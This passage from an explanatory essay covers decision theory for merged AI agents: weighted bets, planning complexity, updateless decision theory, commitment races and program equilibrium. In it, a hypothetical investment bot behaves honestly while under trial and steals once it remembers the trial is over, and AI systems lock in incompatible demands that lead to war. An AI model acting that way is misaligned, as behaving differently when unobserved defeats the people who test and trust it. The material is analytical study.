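But neither agent holds this single probability. Each expects to do worse with an even split than with the bet, and Critch argues that they must either accept the shifting weights or pass up deals they would both prefer.

I think this is convincing only if their disagreement really comes from different priors.

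The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. If Bob is confident because he has seen the baker's order book, Alice should change her mind instead of betting against him. Critch suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for information like this. He also considers having each party state its beliefs as a function of the other's, then looking for a pair of beliefs that satisfies both functions, but there may be several such pairs.

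Another objection is that a party could lose nearly all its influence through bad luck. Suppose that Ada and Ben are equally wrong about the summers, and the true chance of a wet one is 50%. After 100 summers, there is a 37% chance that one of them has at least 57 times the weight of the other. But neither thinks such a loss is likely when they make the deal. If they start with equal weights, the chance under Ada's prior that Ben's weight will ever reach 100 times hers is at most 1%. The same bound holds for Ben, and for any other pair of priors.

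A party can also protect itself by not being too certain. If Party 1 had assigned even a 1% probability to the ice being slippery in the way Party 2 described, the first slip would have cut Party 1's relative weight by a factor of 100 but left it with some influence.

The losing party may also want to leave. Critch and Russell say that built-in bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still uphold the contract after the bets are settled. An idealised merger avoids this problem because the parties have handed over everything they control. In a weaker merger, they can only make bets that the loser will honour. Suppose that Alice and Bob value cake in proportion to its size, and the loser can always take a quarter of it. Each then expects 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7 of a cake, which is better than an even split but less than the 0.9 each would expect if the loser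 got nothing.

Finally, the parties may lie about their beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob are both 90% sure the cake will be red. If they are honest, their weights stay equal and the manager splits the cake. If Alice reports 91%, her weight is slightly higher than Bob's when the cake is red and slightly lower when it is green, so she has a 90% chance of getting the whole cake. Bob could respond by reporting 92%, and they could keep outbidding each other until both report near certainty.

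Diminishing returns weaken this incentive but don't remove it. With Critch's scores, reporting 91% gains Alice nothing, because the manager splits the cake unless one weight is more than twice the other. But reporting 79% gets her the whole cake if it is green and still half if it is red, which raises her expected score from 20 to 21.

Critch leaves misreporting as an open problem and points to the economic literature on honest reporting, which includes some discouraging results. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no procedure can in general guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain, unless someone subsidises it or forces them to take part.

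### What the merged agent has to compute

The merged agent must keep every party's model of the world up to date and plan for all of them at once. The imaginary coin lets us compare this with planning for a single agent. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that finding the best policy takes polynomial time if the agent can see the state of the world. If the agent has only partial information about the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even over a limited number of steps.

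Once the parties have settled their starting weights, this result carries over to the merged agent almost unchanged. The imaginary problem contains one copy of each party's hidden states, so five parties with 1,000 states each give it 5,000. Any method that can plan for one agent using polynomial memory can therefore do the same for the merged agent. The merged agent's problem also can't be easier in general, because two parties who agree about everything are equivalent to one. The main difference is that Critch allows utility to depend in any way on the whole series of states, while the standard results assume a reward that adds up step by step.

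Disagreement can also make planning hard when the world is fully visible, since the agent still can't see the coin. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that see the current state but don't know which of several environments they are in. They asked whether a single policy can meet a long-run goal with probability as close to 1 as desired in every environment. This problem is PSPACE-complete, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of environments.

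The result applies directly to parties who share a goal and disagree only about how the world works. The merged agent faces the same question, because a weighted average of the parties' probabilities of success can approach 1 only if each probability does. This question is easy to answer for two or three parties but becomes hard as the number of parties grows. Finding the best policy when success isn't nearly certain may be harder.

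Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent with only polynomial time and memory while it is running most likely can't follow an optimal policy in every case, even after unlimited preparation before it is switched on.

The problem becomes undecidable when there is no fixed end date. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that when an agent has only probabilistic information about the world and an infinite or indefinite time to act, no program can always tell whether some policy scores above a given threshold. This result also covers merged agents, because a single agent is a special case of a merged one, though Critch's theorem assumes a fixed number of steps.

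The undecidability matters less if the agent discounts the future. If each step counts 5% less than the one before, everything after step 200 makes up less than 0.004% of the highest possible total. An agent that ignores those steps can still get very close to the best score, although planning even 200 steps ahead may be intractable.

According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), polynomial-time methods are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best one. Restricting the agent to policies with a short description makes the problem somewhat easier, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that it remains NP-hard. Even calculating the exact expected score of one short policy is hard, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. Estimating the score from a random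 sample of futures is much easier.

Practical planners give up guarantees of this kind. Desai and colleagues used *point-based value iteration*, which looks for good plans at a sample of possible beliefs and reuses them for the beliefs in between. They needed only 331 points for two parties on a visible grid, but the space of possible weights is harder to cover with more parties. If weights vary in steps of a tenth, there are 11 ways to divide the total between two parties, 1,001 ways for five and about 20 million for twenty, although the agent may only reach a small fraction of them.

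Other planning methods don't require the weights in advance. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) describes exact methods for maximising an agent's score in the worst of several environments. One uses only polynomial memory. Another can take exponential time, but was faster than an earlier exact method on practical test problems. If each environment represented one party's beliefs and goals, methods like these could find the policy that makes the worst-off party's expected utility as high as possible. The parties would then get a bargain and a plan in one step, provided they accept this rule and a common scale for their utilities.

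Sampling works on much larger problems. In 2010, David Silver and Joel Veness published a planner that played a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ possible states by simulating random futures and favouring the moves that turned out well. For each simulation, a merged agent could choose a party at random, in proportion to the current weights, and use that party's model. But a party with 1% of the weight would supply only about ten of every thousand simulations, so the agent could only roughly estimate what was good for that party.

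## Updateless commitments and the cost of choosing a whole policy

Critch's formula lets a merged agent make one decision at a time, but he warned that this may fail if someone can copy or simulate the agent. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You know all this, and the coin has just landed heads.

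Paying loses you $10 and gains you nothing, by the probabilities you now hold. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss. An updateful agent decides by its current probabilities and refuses, so it would have received nothing on tails.

Ngo's trade between paperclip and staple makers has a similar structure to the second orchard. Both sides expect to get more of what they want if each makes whichever product is easy to make in its own universe, so both would agree to this before knowing which kind of universe they were in. A paperclip maker that then found itself in a universe where staples are easy to make would regret the deal.

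But no Omega guarantees that these predictions are right. The paperclip maker gains from making staples only if staple makers elsewhere would make paperclips because they expect it to make staples. If they would make paperclips anyway, or never would, it should keep its materials. If both kinds of universe exist and the paperclip maker values paperclips in all of them, it still gains from a reliable deal after it learns which kind it is in. It needs to be updateless when it cares only about its own universe, or when only one universe is real.

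### The formula

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, on LessWrong in 2009. In his first version, UDT 1.0, an agent that observes o chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[U | the agent responds to o with a].

U is the agent's utility, and E is the expectation according to its prior, even though it has now seen o. In 2010, Dai replaced this with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once:

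π* = argmax over π of E[U | the agent's policy is π].

"Argmax" means the policy π that makes the expression largest. Conditioning on the policy affects both what the agent expects to do and what it expects Omega to predict, so the $100 counts in favour of paying. For a merged agent, the expression to maximise is Critch's weighted sum of the parties' prior expectations.

Dai made the change because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If the agent thinks it will press red in the other round with probability q, the expected payoff in dollars is 5q for red and 10(1 − q) for green. If q is above two thirds, UDT 1.0 presses red,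 possibly in both rounds. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and chooses green both times.

### Versions that have done less reasoning

In Ngo's third proposal, the "logically earlier" versions of an agent are those that have done less reasoning. Reasoning can make an agent abandon a deal, just as observation can. Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $10. If it is even, Omega pays $100 to anyone who would have handed over the $10 if it were odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might give each possibility 50%, and would want to commit to paying. Once it works out that the digit is odd, paying looks like a pure loss.

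Before it observed the coin, the agent gave each outcome a probability of ½. The digit of pi is different because standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. An ideal reasoner's prior therefore already settles the digit, and an agent using UDT 1.1 with that prior refuses to pay. To make the agent pay, its designers need a prior that leaves some mathematical truths uncertain, and they have to decide which ones.

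What the agent does depends on which version of itself chooses the policy. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability of an odd digit is below 10/11. A version that has barely started to think might put that probability at 95% for no good reason, and would then commit to refusing. A version that has thought for a long time may already know the digit. The agent has to do some reasoning to see that a commitment would be valuable, so it needs a way to think about policies without also working out the digit.

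Omega's task is also unclear. If the digit is even, Omega has to predict what the agent would have done if it had found the digit to be odd, but assuming that it is odd leads to a contradiction. Omega could run a copy of the agent with a calculator rigged to give the wrong answer. The result might then depend on whether the agent checks its calculator, which has nothing to do with its willingness to pay.

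*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and others published in 2016, is a well-developed theory of mathematical uncertainty. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes, so that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit it indefinitely. Demski and colleagues explain why this isn't enough for UDT. The algorithm's early probabilities can be almost anything, so the commitments of a very early version would be arbitrary.

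There is also no obvious equivalent of an observation, because the agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even if it sees nothing new. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of probabilities as its observation, and define a policy as a rule that assigns an action to every such list. UDT then requires a probability for each list. But at any given time the algorithm covers only finitely many claims, and a claim that states all of their probabilities is far longer than any of them, so the algorithm does not cover it. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these long claims, which Demski and colleagues think solve the problem of size. They can only conjecture that further rules would make UDT work in this setting, and they consider an earlier version by Demski and Martín Soto poor. The "logically earlier" selves in Ngo's proposal therefore still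 lack a satisfactory definition.

### When an updateless agent would keep its rule

One of Ngo's reasons for wanting updateless agents was that an agent shouldn't want to replace its own decision theory. Updateless agents seem likely to meet this standard because they already do what they would have committed to doing. Demski and colleagues give three theorems on this, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

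The theorem about UDT 1.1 assumes only *policy fairness*, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy under which the agent rewrites itself, there is another under which it only pretends to, then behaves exactly as the rewritten agent would have. The two policies have the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

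This is a weak result, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet predict, whereas any realistic agent does. Fairness also rules out any penalty for thinking. An agent that lost utility for each second of deliberation could gain by replacing UDT with a short list of instructions, even if its behaviour stayed the same. And since the result is only that the agent "never strictly prefers" to modify itself, it may still do so when it is indifferent.

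UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect because it makes each decision separately. For their second theorem, Demski and colleagues add the assumption that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. The button-presser who expects to press red violates this, since green twice is better overall but each green press looks worse. The assumption comes close to stipulating that the agent trusts itself, so Demski and colleagues replace it in their third theorem with narrower ones:

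- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't lead to further modifications.
- Making such a change is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it when the agent would already respond in the new way.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, although it needn't know what it will do.
- It is certain that the response it will choose for one observation alone also belongs to the best pair of responses to that observation and another.
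- It expects "whatever turns out to be best" to do at least as well as the best specific response it can name.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent with limited computing power usually can't know this. The first assumption is also restrictive, because replacing UDT with another decision theory would normally change many responses at once. The theorems make it plausible that updateless agents are stable, but they don't prove it for any agent that could be built.

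### Counting policies

Suppose an agent makes 20 yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two actions. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible series of observations. A policy picks an action for each, so there are 2^(2^20) policies, a number with 315,653 digits.

Usually the agent doesn't need to search through them. Suppose that its choices don't affect the probability of any series o, and that its payoff after o depends only on what it does after o. Then

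E[U | π] = the sum over all o of P(o) × u(o, π(o)),

where u(o, a) is the expected payoff of action a after series o. Each choice appears in exactly one term, so the agent can maximise the terms separately, which takes about 2.1 million evaluations. If it waits to see which series occurs, it needs only two. An updateful agent would make the same choices.

Counterfactual mugging does not fit this pattern because the payoff on tails depends on the response to heads. A single link of this kind adds little computation. Even if Omega linked all the series in separate pairs, the agent could try the four combinations for each of the 524,288 pairs, which again takes about 2.1 million evaluations.

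Whether a link exists depends on how Omega makes its predictions. In another example from Demski and colleagues, the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some demonstration tosses first. Suppose on tails, Omega asks only what the agent would have done after the tosses it actually saw. UDT 1.1 then uses those tosses as evidence, just as an updateful agent would. After nine heads in a row, the chance of another is 10/11 and the agent is indifferent; after ten heads, it refuses to pay. Now suppose Omega instead averages over every series of tosses the agent might have seen, and on tails pays $100 with the overall probability that the agent would have paid. Refusing after ten heads then lowers the agent's expected winnings after every other series too, so it always pays.

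Choosing a policy becomes hard when the links between answers form a network. Suppose Omega publishes a long list of pairs of numbers between 1 and 1,000. It will choose a pair from the list at random and pay the agent $1 if the agent would answer "red" to one number and "green" to the other. The best policy divides the numbers into two groups in a way that splits as many of the listed pairs as possible. This is the *max-cut* problem, which is NP-hard.

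### Agents that forget

Omega could run this test without predicting anything, by asking the agent about one number, erasing the agent's memory and then asking about the other. Game theorists say such an agent has *imperfect recall*, meaning it forgets something it once knew or did. They draw the problem as a tree that branches at every choice and chance event, and group the points that the agent can't tell apart into *information sets*. If the agent can pass through the same information set twice, it is *absentminded*.

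Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that the same model covers an agent with several copies, an agent that others simulate, and one that runs on many machines without constant communication. Ada and Ben's manager would fit this description if there were a separate branch on each distant plot and neither branch could see what the other had seen. If the parties disagree, the tree needs only one more chance event, Critch's imaginary coin.

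Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that an agent with perfect recall can find the best policy to choose in advance, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Planning with partial information is still PSPACE-complete when the input is a short description of the problem, which can be far smaller than the tree. The tree for 20 yes-or-no observations and one choice already has over four million points, and each further observation roughly doubles it.

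With imperfect recall, the problem is hard even when the whole tree is written out. Koller and Megiddo gave an early proof, and Tewolde and colleagues sharpened it in 2023. They consider a tree and a target score, and ask whether any policy has an expected utility of at least the target. Policies may choose actions at random. This question is NP-hard even in each of the following cases:

- The tree is three steps deep and has only one information set.
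- The agent is never absentminded, the tree is four steps deep, and each information set has two actions.
- The agent is never absentminded, the tree is three steps deep, and each information set has three actions.

If the agent could find the best policy quickly, it could also answer this question quickly, so finding the policy is at least as hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that even approximating the best policy is NP-hard for any fixed error below one eighth of the range between the worst and best payoffs. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a policy whose score falls short of the best by at most, say, a tenth of that range.

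Some kinds of forgetting do no harm. In the button example, the agent forgets only its own first choice, which it can work out from its policy if that policy is deterministic. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting *A-loss recall*, and in a one-player game it leaves the best policy easy to find. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) gives two methods for converting other games without absentmindedness into this form, but unless P = NP, no such conversion can be efficient in every case. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that in one-player games, forgetting lowers the best possible score only if the agent is absentminded or chance plays a part. They also show that it is NP-hard to calculate the agent's gain from perfect memory, or even to approximate it within any fixed factor.

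### Settling for a local equilibrium

An agent that can't find the best policy might look for one that it has no reason to change at any single information set, assuming it keeps to the policy everywhere else. This idea has two versions, which differ only for absentminded agents. *Causal decision theory* assumes that the agent changes its action only on this occasion, while *evidential decision theory* assumes that it makes the same change every time it is in that information set.

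A driver passes three identical exits and can't remember how many have gone by. Only the third leads home, which is worth 6 points. A driver who continues with probability c at each exit expects 6c²(1 − c) points, which peaks at 8/9 when c = ⅔. Always exiting scores 0, yet it is an equilibrium under causal decision theory, because a driver who continued just once would leave at the second exit and still score 0. It is not an equilibrium under evidential decision theory, because a driver who tossed a coin at every exit would expect 0.75.

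Exact equilibria can require irrational probabilities, so the results concern approximate equilibria. "Fine precision" in the table means the permitted error can shrink exponentially as the tree grows. "Modest precision" means the method may take time polynomial in one divided by the error.

| What the agent looks for | At fine precision | At modest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that is best in advance (deciding whether a target is reachable) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
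| Evidential equilibrium, with a fixed limit on actions per information set | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS is a class of search problems in which one improves a solution step by step until no single step helps, though this may take exponentially many steps. CLS is the continuous version, where steps can be arbitrarily small. Every CLS problem is also in PLS, and researchers believe CLS is strictly smaller. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving all the problems in either class, but no problem in either class can be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

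Tewolde and colleagues proved most of the causal result in 2023 by showing that causal equilibria are exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. The evidential results come from a 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues. Without the limit on actions, evidential equilibria cannot be computed efficiently even to modest precision, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial expected time. If the agent is never absentminded, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same, and the easier causal results apply to both.

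The policy that is best in advance is always an equilibrium of both kinds, but an equilibrium can be far worse than the best policy. In the button example, pressing red twice is an equilibrium because changing only one press gives nothing, and this holds even if the prize for green is $10 million. In the max-cut game, answering every question at random is an equilibrium that needs no computation. It wins half the time, even when the best policy would always win.

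Causal reasoning takes less computation, and Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes it more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It may, but a merged agent that accepts any equilibrium could miss the gains that led its designers to want updatelessness.

In practice, local methods often do much better than these examples suggest. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several methods on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only 17, all with fairly small trees. A local method called *regret matching+*, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, converged on 55. It took about 23 minutes on the largest problem in their published selection, which had 23 million points. The local methods found an equally good policy on every problem in that selection that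 the commercial solver finished. But on one random problem that the solver didn't finish, it had already reached a score of 1.00, while the local methods stopped between 0.92 and 0.95. The researchers also constructed a case in which all their local methods do arbitrarily badly.

All these methods need the game tree written out in full. With 22 yes-or-no observations and one choice between two actions, the tree has about 17 million points, which is within the range of sizes tested. With 30 observations, it has over four billion. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) looks for more compact ways to describe such games, but it assumes that players always know how many actions have already been taken, which excludes absentmindedness.

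### Forgetful agents and other players

Giving one player a better memory can make every player worse off. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice tries out an investment bot before giving it her money. If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly throughout, because if it cheated it would probably be caught during the trial. Alice can therefore trust it. If the bot can remember, it will behave honestly during the trial and then steal her money. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so both miss out on the gains. An updateless bot could keep its memory and still earn her trust, but only if she could verify that it was updateless.

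With two opposing players, there may be no stable outcome. Tewolde and colleagues describe a footballer who picks a side before the referee's whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before taking a penalty. She scores only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If the goalkeeper dives at random, she should always pick the same side to avoid a mismatch, but then he should always dive that way, and she should switch. Randomising both choices doesn't help her, because they would often fail to match. The game therefore has no equilibrium: whatever strategies the two players use, at least one of them could gain by changing. Deciding whether a game of this kind has an equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and researchers believe the class Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than any in NP.

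## Commitment races and commitments that avoid them

Ngo's third proposal holds each party to the promises that an earlier version of itself would have made, which gives every party a reason to have promised first. Kokotajlo (2019) named this difficulty in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how the present situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. So it gains by binding itself before the other party does, even if it hasn't finished thinking.

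The standard example is the game of chicken, and Ada and Ben face one in their first orchard. Suppose each of them can either insist on 7 crates or be willing to yield. In this table, Ada's crates come first.

| | Ben yields | Ben insists |
|---|---|---|
| Ada yields | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Ada insists | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is the same contest as their January and December vows. Whoever makes a vow that the other hears in time gets 7 crates, but if both vow without knowing of the other's vow, each gets 2.

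An escape clause doesn't solve this. Ada could vow to insist unless she finds that Ben has made the same vow. But if Ben expects her to back down, he will make his own vow unconditional. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, makes this point in an April 2026 agenda. In its example, two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource, and neither can check what the other has done until later.

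### How reasoning can hurt the reasoner

A party chooses "first" if it chooses before it learns what the other will do, even if it chooses later by the clock, and it can learn this by thinking.

Suppose Ada can post Ben a letter announcing her vow. If everyone knows that Ben reads his post, the vow gets her 7 crates and leaves him with 3. If everyone knows that he burns it unread, the vow can't influence him. They might then settle into the equilibrium where each insists half the time and gets 4.5 on average. Ben would do better by being known to burn letters, even though the letter is true and relevant to his decision. Information normally can't hurt a decision-maker, who is free to ignore it, but it hurts Ben because Ada predicts that he will use it.

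If Ben can work out what Ada will do, he has in effect read the letter. He may therefore want to commit before he thinks about her too carefully, and she may want to commit before he does. Kokotajlo argues that the parties would be better off collectively if they all learned more before committing, but that each gains by committing sooner. As a result, they may make their most important decisions when they know least.

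His example in *The Commitment Races problem* is a pair of AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. In the greenhouse example, the same kind of conflict can arise over about half a unit. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Ada is entitled to 6.18 units, which leaves 6.18 for Ben, but under the Nash solution Ben is entitled to 6.67. If each has vowed to accept nothing less, they both get nothing.

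One objection is that clever agents would foresee this and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that pressure to commit early could make them do so before they are clever in the relevant way. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code. He claims that the stakes justify more work on preventing disastrous commitments, not that such commitments are the likely outcome.

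### Why updatelessness does not stop the race

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, argues that being updateless doesn't free agents from commitment races. An updateless agent already does whatever it would have wanted to commit to, but those commitments depend on its prior beliefs about everyone else.

Let p be the probability that Ada's prior gives to Ben insisting. She expects 7 − 5p crates from insisting and 6 − 3p from yielding, so she should insist if p is below one half. If she and Ben each put 40% on the other insisting, both insist. Each expected 5 crates and gets 2. If each had started at 60%, both would have yielded and got 6. Updatelessness doesn't determine which prior they should have, and neither can wait to see what the other does without giving up the advantage of going first. (Ngo's own remedy is the veil of ignorance.)

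Soto thinks this trade-off is unavoidable. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can avoid fights, but others can exploit that dependence. If it ignores what it learns, it is harder to exploit but has to act on whatever it believed when it committed. It can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would also depend on the facts.

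There is an exception if the agent can foresee exactly when a fact will be useful. For example, it could calculate the millionth digit of pi to answer a quiz question, then forget the answer and keep any deals that relied on its not knowing. Agents usually can't foresee their situations in this much detail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of this approach to decision theory, disputed that updateless agents are afraid of information. He argued that such an agent responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted, so it can learn anything safely unless someone specifically punishes it for knowing.

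Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn things and act on them. But the agent still has to use its prior to decide which actions should depend on which facts, and agents with different priors may make incompatible decisions. For example, if Ada's prior gives a 40% chance that Ben will insist, and she thinks his choice won't respond to hers, she can read every letter he sends and still keep her vow to insist. Yudkowsky's reply shows that she needn't be ignorant, but she and Ben still get 2 crates each.

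Another commenter pointed out that a commitment influences others only if they can predict it better than chance, and that prediction takes computation. Ben could let his choice depend on random numbers or obscure memories, so that he would follow only one branch of a calculation while Ada would have to consider many. This would protect him from some vows but make it harder to prove that he had made a reassuring one himself.

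A more flexible proposal is *open-minded updatelessness*, in which an agent does what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted, but still ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that this would prevent some foolish commitments. If Ben made an incompatible demand only because he had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he could correct it after learning about it. But he would still ignore information about Ada's demand, so the two would still be playing chicken.

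The same essay considers a rule that many people find appealing, which is to make fair demands and refuse unfair ones often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If Ada insists on 7 crates, Ben could yield with a probability of just under 80%. She would then expect slightly less than 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6 crates, and a fair deal would give her 6. Ben loses very little by following the rule, since he expects about 2.8 crates instead of the 3 he would get by always yielding.

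Ben's rule works if Ada chooses her demand in response to it. She may instead reason that most people yield to a firm demand, and make hers without looking at his rule, just as he fixed his rule without looking at her demand. Ben can't assume she will reason as he does just because they share a decision theory, since they may differ in how they model the problem, what evidence they notice, and which opponents they have met before.

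Being updateless could also be bad for an agent's long-term survival. Soto compares an agent that always insists to a gambler who stakes everything on favourable odds. Such an agent does very well against opponents who yield and very badly against the rest, so more cautious agents might outlast it. But cautious agents might also lose most of their resources to exploitation, and he doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

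*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that an agent could resist influence by not simulating the other party until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hopes the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster.

A different protocol would make all commitments provisional for a fixed period. Each party would then confirm or withdraw its commitment, and could base this choice on the others' decisions. This would help Ada and Ben if they both vowed to insist without knowing about each other. But its inventor concedes that the protocol could start new races over who confirms first.

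### What it costs to find the best commitment

Suppose Ada wins the race, so Ben sees her commitment and then chooses his best reply. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, with Ada as the *leader* and Ben as the *follower*. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that an algorithm can find the leader's best commitment in polynomial time if there are two players, the payoffs are known and each player's options are explicitly listed.

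The method is to consider each of Ben's replies in turn. Suppose Ada commits to insisting with probability x, using a randomising device that Ben can inspect but can't predict.

- Ben is willing to yield if x is at least one half. In that range Ada expects 6 + x crates, so her best choice is x = 1, which gives her 7.
- Ben is willing to insist if x is at most one half. Ada then expects 3 − x, so her best choice is x = 0, which gives her 3.

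Ada picks the better of the two and insists on it. In a larger game, each of these steps is a linear program, with one for each of the follower's options. Finding the best equilibrium when both players choose at the same time is NP-hard, so going first can save Ada computation as well as get her more crates.

The problem becomes NP-hard if the leader is uncertain about the follower's payoffs. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ben is a stubborn type who always insists. If Ada insists too, she expects 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4 crates. She does better by committing to toss a coin. The ordinary Ben is then just willing to yield, so she averages 6.5 crates against him and 2.5 against the stubborn Ben. Overall, she expects 0.4 × 6.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 4.1 crates.

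This is still easy with two types, but 20 types with two possible replies each give 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of replies, and the same method would need a linear program for each combination. Later work found that even approximating the best commitment is hard for many games of this kind. Adding a third player also makes the problem NP-hard, even if all the payoffs are known.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, let the leader commit to payments that depend on the outcome as well as to a strategy. Finding the optimal commitment takes polynomial time in some versions of the problem and is NP-hard in others.

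These results probably understate the difficulty for an updateless agent. Its options are whole policies, which may be too numerous to list, and a real opponent could be any of a vast number of types. The results also assume that everyone knows who the leader is, but in a commitment race the parties are competing for that role.

### Programs that read each other

A commitment can be conditional rather than a flat demand. Ada could bind herself to help Ben if, and only if, he has bound himself to help her. But if Ben makes a matching promise, each promise refers to the other, so neither seems to have a definite meaning until the other does.

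Game theorists study this problem by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose Ada and Ben are again farming separately and swapping harvests. If both trade honestly, each gets 6 crates. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 8 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 2. Without binding promises, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so this is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

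*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the simplest solution, which Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2004 and others had found earlier. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise cheats. If Ada submits this program, Ben gets 6 crates by submitting a copy and at most 2 by submitting anything else. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*. It is very fragile, because one extra space in Ben's program would make both programs cheat.

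A sturdier program would predict the other program's choice and copy it. It could make the prediction by running the other program, but if Ada's and Ben's programs each begin by running the other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that immediately cooperates with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its answer. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is certain to end, after an average of 100 runs if the probability is 1%, and every program in the chain cooperates. If Ben instead submits a program that always cheats, Ada's program cooperates only 1% of the time, and Ben expects 2.06 crates.

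Programs can also use proof instead of simulation. Ada's program could search for a proof that Ben's will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. Ben's program does the same, so each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Both can still cooperate because of *Löb's theorem*, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can prove X itself. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of X, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. The system can prove this by examining the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X, and both programs will find that proof and cooperate.

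That argument assumes that the programs can search indefinitely. In 2019, Critch proved a version for programs that stop after checking all proofs up to a fixed length. The two programs can differ, and so can their limits, provided both limits are large enough. This is possible because a large number can be written in few characters. A proof can describe a search of all proofs up to a billion characters long while being much shorter itself, so that search can include it.

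A variant that Critch recommends rests on *Payor's lemma*, which has a much shorter proof. Each program cooperates if it can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", which we can call S. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If X is true, then S is true, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is always true.
2. So if there is a proof of X, there is also a proof of S.
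3. If there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate, so X is true. This is how their designers wrote them.
4. Combining steps 2 and 3, if there is a proof of X, then X is true. This is S.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof of S, so there is a proof of S.
6. By step 3, X is true, and both programs cooperate.

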